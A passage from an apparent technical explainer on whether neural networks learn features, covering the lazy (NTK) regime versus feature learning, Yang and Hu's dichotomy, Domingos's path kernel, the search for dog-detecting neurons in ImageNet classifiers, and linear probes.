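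and draw all the weights $a_j$ and $c_j$ from a standard normal distribution. Each term of the sum has size around 1 and a random sign. A sum of $n$ such terms has size around $\sqrt n$, so the factor in front keeps the output at around 1 for every width.

Now take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a single example $x_1$, for which the output is too large by $e$. The incoming weights of neuron $j$ change by $-\eta e\,c_j\,\sigma'(a_j\cdot x_1)\,x_1/\sqrt n$. The neuron's value for another input $x$ therefore changes by about

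$$\Delta h_j(x)\approx-\frac{\eta e}{\sqrt n}\,c_j\,\sigma'(a_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(a_j\cdot x_1)\,(x_1\cdot x),$$

which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The output doesn't shrink with it. To find the effect on the output, we multiply each $\Delta h_j$ by $c_j/\sqrt n$ and add up. The random sign of $c_j$ then appears twice and cancels:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_jc_j\,\Delta h_j(x)\approx-\eta e\,(x_1\cdot x)\,\frac1n\sum_jc_j^2\,\sigma'(a_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(a_j\cdot x_1).$$

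Every neuron has moved in the direction that its own outgoing weight makes useful, so $n$ tiny contributions add up to a change of ordinary size. The outgoing weights change too, and contribute $-\eta e\,\frac1n\sum_jh_j(x)h_j(x_1)$. A third contribution, from the two changes acting together, vanishes as $n$ grows. The total is $-\eta e\,\Theta(x,x_1)$ with

$$\Theta(x,z)=\frac1n\sum_jh_j(x)h_j(z)+\frac{x\cdot z}{n}\sum_jc_j^2\,\sigma'(a_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(a_j\cdot z).$$

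Both terms are averages over neurons. By the law of large numbers, they converge to values that depend on the architecture and not on the random initialization. Training barely changes these averages because no single neuron changes much.

The table gives the orders of magnitude, with all constants set to 1.

| Width | Change in one neuron | Length of the change in $h(x)$ | Length of $h(x)$ | Change in the output |
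|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

Training moves the representation as a whole by a distance that does not change with width. As the network gets wider, this distance shrinks relative to the representation's length, and the inner products $h(x)\cdot h(z)/n$ converge to their values before training. Researchers call this the lazy regime.

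In the 1990s, Radford Neal proved that infinitely wide networks with random weights become Gaussian processes, a probabilistic relative of kernel machines. Pleiss and Cunningham's *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* quotes him calling this limit "disappointing", because "infinite networks do not have hidden units that represent 'hidden features'". The paper makes his complaint precise for Bayesian networks, which average over all settings of the weights in proportion to how well each one fits the data. At finite width, the average prediction mixes functions from many different kernels, and the labels influence the mixture, but at infinite width only a single kernel remains, and it doesn't depend on the data. In the paper's example, a very narrow model fits a function with a sudden jump, while the infinitely wide version can't, because its kernel treats every region of the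 input the same way.

### The dichotomy

The factor $1/\sqrt n$ is a choice, and another option is $1/n$ with a learning rate $n$ times larger. Training then changes each neuron's incoming weights by an amount that doesn't depend on the width. The output starts near zero, because the random terms nearly cancel when divided by $n$, but training aligns them and the output grows to ordinary size. The network still has an infinite-width limit, and in that limit the incoming weights still change during training.

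Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, worked out which choices lead to which behaviour. They considered fully connected networks of any depth, in which the factor multiplying each layer's weights, the spread of each layer's initial random weights, and the learning rate each scale as a separate power of the width $n$. They excluded choices that make the activations or outputs grow without bound and choices that leave the function unchanged by training. For the rest, they calculated an exponent $r\ge0$ such that training changes the activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer by about $n^{-r}$.

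If $r=0$, the network learns features, which they define as a change in that layer's neurons that doesn't shrink with width. If $r>0$, there is a fixed kernel $K$ such that every step of training on an example $(x_t,y_t)$ changes the function by

$$f_{t+1}(x)=f_t(x)-\eta\,K(x,x_t)\,\ell'(f_t(x_t),y_t),$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The usual NTK scaling has $r=\tfrac12$. Since $r$ can't be both zero and positive, an infinite-width limit in this class either learns features or follows kernel gradient descent, and never does both.

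The theorem is stronger than it may seem, because the kernel case is defined only by the function the network computes, not by its neurons. Yang and Hu also proved that feature learning always changes the inner products between representations. Their class therefore contains no limit in which training merely rotates the representation, changing all the neurons without making any new concept easier to read.

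The theorem assumes that the nonlinearity is tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU, and that the number of training steps stays fixed while the width grows. It fails for a linear network in which only the first layer learns, since that network meets both definitions. The theorem also describes only the limit of infinite width. Default settings in the software library PyTorch lead to the kernel limit once the learning rate is small enough to keep training stable, but Yang and Hu stress that this doesn't contradict the feature learning seen in networks of finite width. An ordinary image classifier has finite width, so it isn't necessarily a kernel machine even if a sequence of ever wider networks would converge to one.

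### Word analogies

Yang and Hu tested the difference on Word2Vec, an early method of representing words as vectors. The network receives the words around a gap in a sentence and learns to tell the missing word from words drawn at random. Each input word is a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. The network has one hidden layer with no nonlinearity, so a word's representation is its column of the first weight matrix.

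After training, they tested these representations on analogies. To answer "what is to *queen* as *man* is to *woman*?", they computed $h(\text{man})-h(\text{woman})+h(\text{queen})$ and picked the word whose representation had the largest inner product with the result. The correct answer is "king". Success on many such questions means that a difference such as "man" minus "woman" also works as a direction for other pairs of words. The two training texts came from Wikipedia and had vocabularies of 71,291 and 142,276 words.

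| Training text | Kernel limit | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Feature-learning limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 0.0% | 41.58% | 42.56% | 43.31% |
| fil9 | 0.0% | 54.24% | 55.69% | 56.45% |

The zeros in the kernel column come from a proof, not a measurement. Before training, the columns for different words are independent random vectors, so their inner products are unrelated to the words' meanings. In the kernel limit, training changes the vectors too little to alter the ranking of these inner products. Each answer is therefore a random draw from the vocabulary, which for text8 has a 1 in 71,288 chance of being correct.

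They also plotted the representations of large US cities and of US states along the two directions of greatest variation. In the kernel limit, the two groups are mixed at random. In the feature-learning limit they separate, and the separation improves from width 64 to infinite width. Neither training nor the choice of directions used labels for "city" or "state". The plot only illustrates the result with hand-picked words, but together with the analogy scores it is good evidence that the feature-learning network passes the first two of the four tests. The concepts are readable, and the comparison shows that training produced them, because the kernel limit keeps the untrained representation.

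In a second experiment, a network practised on one set of handwritten characters, then had to recognise new ones, choosing between five after seeing a single example of each. The inputs were images, and the network kept its output layer between practice and test, so the kernel limit wasn't bound to fail. The feature-learning limit of a linear network reached 66.4% accuracy, against 41.7% for the kernel limit of the same network and 47.8% for the NTK of a ReLU network, so learning features helped more than having a nonlinearity.

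The wider networks generally did better in both experiments, but Pleiss and Cunningham found that regularised networks became worse beyond a certain width, at most 500 to 1,000 neurons. The scaling probably explains much of the disagreement, because Pleiss and Cunningham's networks approach a fixed kernel as they get wider and Yang and Hu's do not.

The fourth test is whether another run would find the same directions. In the limits that Yang and Hu study, the inner products $h(x)\cdot h(z)/n$ converge to fixed numbers at every step of training. In theory, then, two runs with different random starts but the same data in the same order would end with the same table of inner products, and so with the same representation up to a rotation. This holds for both kinds of limit, but in the kernel limit the shared table is that of the untrained network.

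### Does a lazy network learn features after all?

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, object that the Word2Vec experiment was an especially unfavourable case. The words were one-hot vectors, so any two different words had inner product zero, and the hidden layer had no nonlinearity. With two hidden layers and ReLU, different words have correlated representations before training, and training might then produce useful changes even in the lazy regime. They trained such a network on part of the text8 data and measured how far the last hidden layer moved from its starting value, averaged over the inputs. The third row and last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures and the scaling above.

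| | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 | Measured ratio | Ratio in the lazy regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the layer's change | 4.90 | 10.56 | 2.16 | 1 |
| Largest change in one neuron | 0.096 | 0.138 | 1.44 | about 0.6 |
| Typical change in one neuron | 0.049 | 0.061 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

St-Arnaud and colleagues conclude that the individual neurons stay close to their starting values while the layer as a whole does not. The layer's change had length 4.90, which required at least 2,600 neurons because no neuron changed by much more than 0.096. But the earlier table shows that a change of constant length is expected in the lazy regime, so movement alone doesn't contradict Yang and Hu.

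The trend between the two widths is harder to reconcile with the claim. In a lazy network, tripling the width should leave the length of the change about the same and reduce the change in each neuron by around 40%. Here the length more than doubled, and both the largest and the typical change in a neuron increased. These two networks were therefore not behaving like lazy networks, perhaps because the learning rate was too high or the training too long. St-Arnaud and colleagues don't report the learning rate. Their result is evidence that very wide networks can still be outside the lazy regime, but not that networks in the lazy regime learn features.

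The layer's length before training, which is needed to judge the relative size of the movement, isn't reported either. If the neurons start with values of around 1, that length is about 100 at width 10,000 and 173 at width 30,000, and the layer moved by 5% and 6% of it. If one-hot inputs make the starting values much smaller, the relative movement could be far larger. In either case, the initial length should grow by a factor of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ between the two widths, so the relative movement increased, whereas in a lazy network it would have fallen.

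St-Arnaud and colleagues show theoretically that the inner product between the representations of two inputs changes during training, with probability 1, even as the last hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. This is compatible with the dichotomy, because Yang and Hu divide the inner product by the width. If an inner product of around 10,000 changes by 1, the change would make little difference to anyone trying to read a concept from it. St-Arnaud and colleagues also write that Yang and Hu's theory depends on networks without a nonlinearity. That is true of the Word2Vec experiment but not of the dichotomy theorem, which assumes tanh or a smooth ReLU.

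The correlation between words at the start doesn't help much either. By the formula that St-Arnaud and colleagues use for wide ReLU layers, two inputs with correlation $\rho$ in one layer have correlation

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\arcsin\rho}{\pi}+\frac{\rho}{2}$$

in the next. Different one-hot words start at $\rho=0$, which gives $1/\pi\approx0.32$ in the first hidden layer and about 0.49 in the second. These numbers are the same for every pair of words. Before training, "king" is exactly as similar to "queen" as it is to "gravel", apart from random scatter. Any knowledge of meaning would have to come from training, and St-Arnaud and colleagues give no analogy score that would show whether it did.

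When a lazy layer does move, the movement may or may not give a concept a direction. In the one-hidden-layer network above, the formula for $\Delta h_j(x)$ contains the outgoing weight $c_j$, so the hidden representation of every input moves along the vector $c$ of outgoing weights, apart from the effect of the factors $\sigma'$, which for ReLU switch some neurons off. If the label is "dog", a photograph's position along $c$ comes to reflect whether it contains a dog, and the network uses this information.

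However, $c$ is a random vector from before training, and training turns it by an angle of only about $1/\sqrt n$. Someone who knew $c$ could find the change, but a probe would have trouble. Probes that penalise the length of their direction, such as a support vector machine, depend on the data only through the inner products between representations. In the limit, training does not change these inner products, so such a probe would detect "dog" about as well in the untrained layer as in the trained one. It might detect "dog" quite well in both, but this would be because a very wide random layer can separate many labellings, not because of training. The same argument applies to concepts that nobody labelled, such as grass. The lazy network's hidden layers therefore fail the second test, much as the support vector machine's feature space did.

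### What fixed features cost in examples

A lazy network can still fit any labels for which its kernel matrix is invertible. The main disadvantage of its fixed features is that it can need many more examples to learn the underlying rule. Suppose the rule is still $y=x_1x_2$, as in the previous section, but the input now has 1,000 independent coordinates with equal variance, 998 of them irrelevant. The NTK of a fully connected network with normally distributed weights has the same rotational symmetry as the Gaussian kernel, so it gives $x_1x_2$ the same eigenvalue as every other product $x_ix_j$. This divides the kernel's sensitivity among about 500,000 products. By the learning formula of Canatar and colleagues, the kernel needs on the order of 500,000 examples to recover a good part of any one of them.

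The number of examples a fixed kernel needs to learn a polynomial of degree $p$ in $d$ equally variable coordinates grows as $d^p$, even if the polynomial depends on only two of the coordinates. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) showed in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* that kernels need fewer examples when the inputs vary most along the directions that matter for the label. They suggest that this is often true of photographs, which would explain why kernels sometimes do nearly as well as networks at image classification. In support, they found that kernels lost much more accuracy than networks when the training images were altered so that this was less true.

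Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved that a network outside the lazy regime can find the relevant directions. They considered a polynomial of degree $p$ that depends on only $r$ directions of a normally distributed input. After one removes the constant and linear parts of the labels, the first gradient for a neuron with incoming weights $a$ is roughly proportional to $Ha$, where $H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. For $x_1x_2$, this matrix sends $(a_1,a_2,a_3,\dots)$ to $(a_2,a_1,0,\dots)$. One large step therefore turns every neuron's incoming weights towards the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the rest of training can proceed almost as if the other 998 coordinates didn't exist.

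The theorem's bound on the number of examples is of order $d^2r+dr^p$. With $d=1{,}000$, $r=2$ and $p=4$, this is about two million, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with $10^{12}$ for a kernel. For a polynomial of degree two, such as $x_1x_2$, the bound is no better than the kernel's. The theorem also requires $H$ to be nonzero in every relevant direction, which excludes targets like $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, whose second derivatives average to zero.

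The network identifies the plane here, but not the separate directions $x_1$ and $x_2$ within it. Identifying the plane already helps with learning other concepts. Damian and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed to learn a second polynomial in the same plane from the trained representation doesn't depend on $d$. Training a lazy network on the first task gives no such benefit.

### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

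Pedro Domingos argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that the contrast between networks and kernels is largely an illusion. According to him, deep networks don't so much discover new representations as store their training examples and compare new inputs with them. His proof begins with the exact equation for $df(x)/dt$ given above. Let $\Theta_t$ be the tangent kernel at time $t$, and $\ell_i'(t)$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example $i$. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

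$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_i\alpha_i(x)\,K(x,x_i),\qquad K(x,z)=\int_0^T\Theta_t(x,z)\,dt,$$

$$\alpha_i(x)=-\frac{\int_0^T\ell_i'(t)\,\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt}{\int_0^T\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt}.$$

Domingos calls $K$ the path kernel. He uses "approximately" in his title because real training takes finite steps, while this version is continuous.

The formula is correct, but it differs from the kernel classifiers of the previous section in two ways. The first, which Domingos himself notes, is that the weights $\alpha_i(x)$ depend on the new input $x$. This makes the formula much less informative, because if the weights may vary freely with $x$, one can write almost any function in this form with almost any kernel by choosing suitable weights. The $\alpha_i(x)$ become constants if $\Theta_t$ doesn't change during training, as in the lazy regime.

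The second difference is that the path kernel depends on the labels. A very small network shows this. Let $f(x)=c\,(a\cdot x)$, with two inputs, one hidden neuron and no nonlinearity. Its tangent kernel is

$$\Theta(x,z)=(a\cdot x)(a\cdot z)+c^2\,(x\cdot z).$$

Suppose the weights start small and satisfy $c^2=\lVert a\rVert^2$, a relation that continuous training preserves. If the label is $x_1$, successful training ends with $c=1$ and $a=(1,0)$, or with both signs reversed, and the kernel becomes $2x_1z_1+x_2z_2$. If the label is $x_2$, the kernel becomes $x_1z_1+2x_2z_2$. For the same inputs, the network becomes more sensitive to similarity along the direction that determines the label. A kernel that changes in this way has learned a feature, so Domingos's theorem is compatible with all the differences between the two sides of the dichotomy. A later section covers kernel machines that deliberately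 stretch their inputs like this, using a matrix called the average gradient outer product.

### Linear in the weights, linear in the activations

A very wide network in the lazy regime is nearly linear in its weights. This does not imply the linear representation hypothesis, which says that concepts correspond to directions in the network's activations.

The simplest counterexample is $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, which is exactly linear in its weights and represents an input as the pair $(x_1,x_2)$. The concept "the two inputs agree" has no direction in that representation, as the XOR example showed. In a lazy ReLU network, the label does have a direction in the space of gradients, which has one coordinate for every weight. The gradient's coordinates for the incoming weights of neuron $j$ are $c_j\,\sigma'(a_j\cdot x)\,x/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma'$ is either 0 or 1. These coordinates differ from the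 activations $h_j(x)$, and the direction belongs only to the label that the network was trained on.

The inference also fails in the other direction. The output of the Word2Vec network is a product of two weight matrices, so it isn't linear in the weights. Cities separate from states in the limit where this nonlinearity matters and both matrices change substantially, but not in the kernel limit, where the linear approximation becomes exact.

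## Looking for a dog neuron in ImageNet networks

Outside the kernel limit, training changes a network's representations, and nonlinearities such as ReLU give individual neurons a special status. Training could therefore produce a single neuron that stands for "dog". Researchers have looked for such neurons mainly in image classifiers, especially those trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. About a hundred of these categories are dog breeds, but none is for dogs in general, so a "dog" neuron would represent a concept that has no label of its own.

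Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image, so each filter produces a coarse map of values. Here each filter counts as one neuron.

### Single neurons and random directions

Researchers usually found out what a neuron responds to by looking at the images that activate it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked whether this works better for neurons than for other directions. For neuron $i$, they picked the held-out images with the largest $e_i\cdot h(x)$, and for a random vector $v$, those with the largest $v\cdot h(x)$.

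"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that scored highest along random directions in the same layer. On handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the network whose success on ImageNet in 2012 popularised deep learning, the top images for both neurons and random directions also shared recognisable features. The paper concluded that the neurons are no better than a random set of axes for reading meaning from a layer.

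If so, we would learn little from finding a neuron whose top images are all dogs, since a random direction might give the same result. But the evidence was a few short rows of images, compared by eye. Szegedy and colleagues noted that this kind of analysis doesn't explain what happens on the rest of the inputs.

### Scoring neurons against labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a score. They assembled a set of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears. The concepts range from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron they found the threshold that its values exceed at only 0.5% of all positions, enlarged its map to the size of the image and marked every pixel above the threshold. The neuron's score for a concept is the intersection over union,

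$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels that are both marked and labelled}}{\text{pixels that are marked, labelled or both}},$$

summed over the data set. They called a neuron a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04.

To see how demanding this is, suppose dogs cover 200,000 of the 10 million pixels in a data set, and a neuron marks 50,000 pixels, or 0.5% of the total.

| Marked pixels that show a dog | Share of marked pixels | IoU |
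|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (chance) | 2% | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.042 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 0.111 |
| 50,000 (best possible) | 100% | 0.250 |

In this example, a neuron counts as a dog detector even if only 20% of the area it marks contains a dog. That is ten times the rate expected by chance, but far less accurate than most people would expect a detector to be.

Bau and colleagues then repeated the test of neurons against random directions. They randomly rotated the last convolutional layer, which has 256 neurons, of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation removed no information from the layer. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), reports that retraining the later layers on the rotated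 representation gave 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation. Rotation also reduced the number of detectors in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

This finding and that of Szegedy and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. If one neuron responds to dogs with values up to 100 and another responds to cars with values up to 60, the direction halfway between them gives the best dog photographs a score of about 71 and the best car photographs about 42. Its top ten images could all be dogs, so it would look like a dog direction. But marking everything above 30 would include both dogs and cars, so the overlap with either label would be poor. The longer version includes a real case. For the concept "head", the top image patches of a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but its overlap over the whole data set was lower than that of the best single neuron.

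Szegedy and colleagues also used a looser standard, requiring only that the images have something in common, whereas Bau and colleagues required a match with a concept on their list. Directions that match a named concept are therefore more common among the neurons than among random directions, though the rotated directions still detected a fifth as many concepts.

### The dog-head circuit

The overlap score does not reveal how a network computes a neuron's value. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, investigated this for a neuron in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The neuron responds to dog heads whichever way they face. They traced the weights leading to it through four layers:

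1. Neurons in earlier layers respond to parts of a head, such as eyes, snouts and fur.
2. One group of neurons combines these into dog heads facing left, and a mirror-image group combines them into heads facing right. Each group has negative weights to the other, so evidence for one orientation counts against the other.
3. Further along the two pathways, some neurons respond to a head together with a neck. Their weights are positive for a head only on the correct side of the neck.
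4. The final neurons add the two pathways together. The regions where they accept a head extend in different directions for the two orientations, so that the snout ends up in the same place.

A toy version shows what the negative weights contribute. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. The two pathways compute $\text{ReLU}(l-r)$ and $\text{ReLU}(r-l)$, and the final neuron computes their sum, $|l-r|$. A left-facing head with $(l,r)=(5,1)$ gives 4, and so does a right-facing head with $(1,5)$. A jumble of eyes and fur with $(3,3)$ gives 0. A neuron that added $l$ and $r$ would give 6 for all three.

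This is stronger evidence for a dog-related neuron than a row of dog photographs, because the weights explain why the neuron responds as it does. Olah and colleagues also generated images that maximise the neuron's value, and these contained dog-like shapes. But they point out that some parts of the head influence the final neurons more directly, bypassing the two pathways, and they had not yet tested their account by editing the weights. The concept is also narrower than "dog", since a photograph can show a dog without showing its head. And no single neuron is *the* dog neuron, because the network has many neurons for dog-related features.

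### Neurons that respond to several things

Neuron 4e:55 in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that Olah and colleagues generated for this neuron contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle visual feature common to all three. They call such neurons polysemantic. The 2016 paper *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* had already described similar neurons in fully connected layers, where every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. The image generated for one of them is a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

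Polysemantic neurons also make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections.

One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, so these neurons respond to some photographs that contain no dog. Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition (explained in a later section), which allows a layer to store more concepts than it has neurons.

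### Deleting neurons

To find out whether a network uses a neuron, one can delete it, by setting its value to zero for every input, and see what changes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this for three networks and compared the damage with each neuron's class selectivity,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

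where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average value for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over the other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

Selective neurons were no more important than the others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage done by deleting it was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10's small photographs it was −0.428, so deleting selective neurons tended to do less harm, although early layers accounted for most of this. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, deleting selective neurons again did no more damage than deleting others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading.

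Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, answered that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They took an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place and deleted a neuron that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 changes the average by only 0.06 points, so it can be easy to miss in the overall figure. For more than half of the neurons in the same layer, deleting the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Deleting more selective neurons tended to cause larger losses on individual classes.

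However, deleting a single neuron usually caused only a partial loss of accuracy. Deleting the five most important neurons for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40. Several neurons therefore contribute to recognising each class. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) likewise concludes that classifiers break scenes down into visual concepts represented by individual neurons.

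Redundancy between neurons could affect both results, because they rely on deletion. If two neurons do the same job, deleting either one may have little effect, even though the job matters. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by controlling selectivity during training. They subtracted $\alpha$ times the average selectivity from the training loss, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selective neurons and a positive one encourages them.

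Discouraging selectivity during training raised accuracy by over 2% in one network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet. In another, trained on CIFAR-10, average selectivity could be cut by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. Discouraging selectivity in individual neurons also reduced it in mixtures of neurons, so the training had not merely moved it from one to the other.

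A layer without selective neurons can still contain the information needed to recognise a class. Suppose 400 neurons have an average value of 1.1 for dogs and 1.0 for everything else, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Each neuron has a selectivity of about 0.05 and is almost useless by itself. But their sum averages 440 for dogs and 400 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 20, so it separates dogs from other things fairly well.

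These experiments concern classes, but the relevant concept isn't always a class. If ImageNet had exactly 100 dog breeds, a perfect dog neuron, with value 1 for every dog and 0 otherwise, would have a selectivity of 0.82, while a neuron for a single breed could reach 1. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features other than classes. So Leavitt and Morcos have shown that networks don't need neurons specialised for their output classes, but not that they don't need neurons for dog heads or beds.

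### Is a selective neuron a detector?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined neurons that counted as detectors under earlier measures. They ran about 720,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs through AlexNet. Of the 60 images that most activated one neuron, 59 (98%) showed monarch butterflies, well above the 75% threshold for a detector in some earlier work. The neuron's class selectivity was 0.92.

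But the data contained 1,241 photographs of Monarch butterflies, so a threshold that admits only the top 60 images leaves out 95% of them. The neuron's value was zero for 72 of the butterfly photographs. When Gale and colleagues used the threshold that best balances hits against false alarms, over 99% of the images above it were not Monarch butterflies.

This last figure makes the neuron look worse than it is, because Monarch butterflies are rare in the data. Just 1% of the other photographs is about 7,200 images, nearly six times the number of butterflies, so even a detector that wrongly accepted only that 1% would produce mostly false alarms. The number of butterflies the neuron misses is stronger evidence against it. No hidden neuron in the network ranked more than 8% of any class above all images from other classes.

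They also showed people generated images for each neuron and asked whether the images contained a recognisable object. In the two hidden layers tested, fewer than 5% of the neurons had images in which at least 80% of the people saw an object, compared with 59% in the output layer. One of these few hidden neurons, conv5.183, comes close to being a dog neuron. People described its images as "dogs", and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever. However, the class with the highest average value was "monitor", so whether it is a dog neuron depends on whether one looks at its highest values or its averages.

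Gale and colleagues found similar problems in newer networks when they examined the neurons with the best Network Dissection scores for "bus". Their finding is compatible with the rotation experiment, because neurons can match concepts better than random directions do and still be poor detectors.

### Has scale made neurons cleaner?

In the Network Dissection experiments, deeper networks had detectors for more concepts, and the 152-layer ResNet had the most. But ResNet had many more neurons in the layer tested. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of neurons, VGG, an older and shallower network, had the highest ratio. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer produced detectors for more concepts, but widening it further added few.

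*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could understand neurons in nine vision models, using the two most common ways of showing what a neuron responds to. Neurons were no easier to understand in larger models or in models trained on more data, and they seemed harder to understand in the newest models than in older ones.

More recent work does not clearly show that this has changed. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) separates "Rosetta" neurons, which have a counterpart in another model, from the rest. The title indicates that selectivity develops differently in the two groups as models grow, in which case an average over all neurons could hide the change. The study judges whether a neuron responds to one thing by showing the 20 images that activate it most to a language model, GPT-5.4. This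 is much faster than asking people, but like the first experiments in 2013, it considers only the strongest responses.

High scores can also come from selecting the best neurons. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) used language models to check one-sentence descriptions of 430 neurons, and on average a description fitted about 83% of a neuron's top images. But these were the 20 neurons per layer whose top images were most alike, in a network trained by an unusual method. The result shows that such neurons exist but doesn't show that they are typical.

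Attempts to train networks whose neurons each respond to a single concept have also had mixed results. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) found no improvement in vision transformers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its main measure uses the class labels as concepts, so it could miss neurons that respond selectively to a texture or an object part. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, reports that it is unsettled whether such neurons help or harm a network's performance.

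### The four tests

Many neurons carry more information about a nameable concept than a random direction usually does. But reading a concept from one neuron is unreliable, as the missed butterflies show. A classifier that combines several neurons may do much better.

There is good evidence that networks learn their object detectors. Bau and colleagues followed an AlexNet through training and found that object detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps. The training task also affects which detectors a network has. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no neurons for colours. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network to recognise places, two neurons that had detected dogs came to detect horses and cows, while another changed from white dogs to waterfalls. When they retrained a place-recognition network on ImageNet, several neurons became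 dog detectors. A fixed kernel's feature space cannot change in this way.

Deleting the bed neuron hurt the network's performance on classes for which beds matter and had little effect on most others. This is direct evidence that the network uses the neuron. Such evidence exists only for some neurons, and each usually carries only part of the network's information about a class. For the dog-head neuron, the evidence of use comes from reading the weights.

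The dog-head neuron is identifiable if retraining the network produces the same neuron, allowing for reordering of the neurons and, with ReLU, positive rescaling. Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet from three other random starts and found similar numbers of detectors each time, but similar counts don't show that each neuron has a counterpart in the other runs. Olah and colleagues found curve neurons in four architectures, but called their evidence that features recur across models anecdotal. They also warn that two neurons can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as the texture of fur and the body of a dog. None of this establishes that a second training run would produce the same dog-head neuron, whereas retraining a support vector machine on the same data is guaranteed to find the same $w$.

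## Reading concepts out of a network with linear and kernel probes

To combine the evidence from all the neurons in a layer, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from a trained network's representations of labelled examples. The probe's accuracy depends on both the representation and what the probe can learn by itself, which makes the result harder to interpret.

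### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate probe to each of many layers in several image classifiers. Each probe computes

$$\text{softmax}(W h(x) + b),$$

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to give the correct labels a high probability, and leaves the network's own weights alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe comes down to a single direction $w$ and an offset.

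This training problem is convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum. But it has no solution if a flat boundary separates the examples perfectly, because doubling $w$ and $b$ then always improves the fit, and the weights grow without limit. A penalty on the length of $w$ fixes this and makes $w$ unique, as it is for a support vector machine.

In ResNet-50, linear probes for the 1,000 ImageNet categories misclassified 99% of validation images when applied to the raw pixels. The error fell to 87% after four of the network's 16 blocks, 67% after ten and 31% after all 16. It fell because later layers hold the information about the label in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. A later layer can't contain more of that information than the earlier layer from which the network computes it.

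Training is only partly responsible for that form. In a small network for handwritten digits whose weights were still random, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. A low probe error in a trained network is therefore not enough to pass the second of the four tests.

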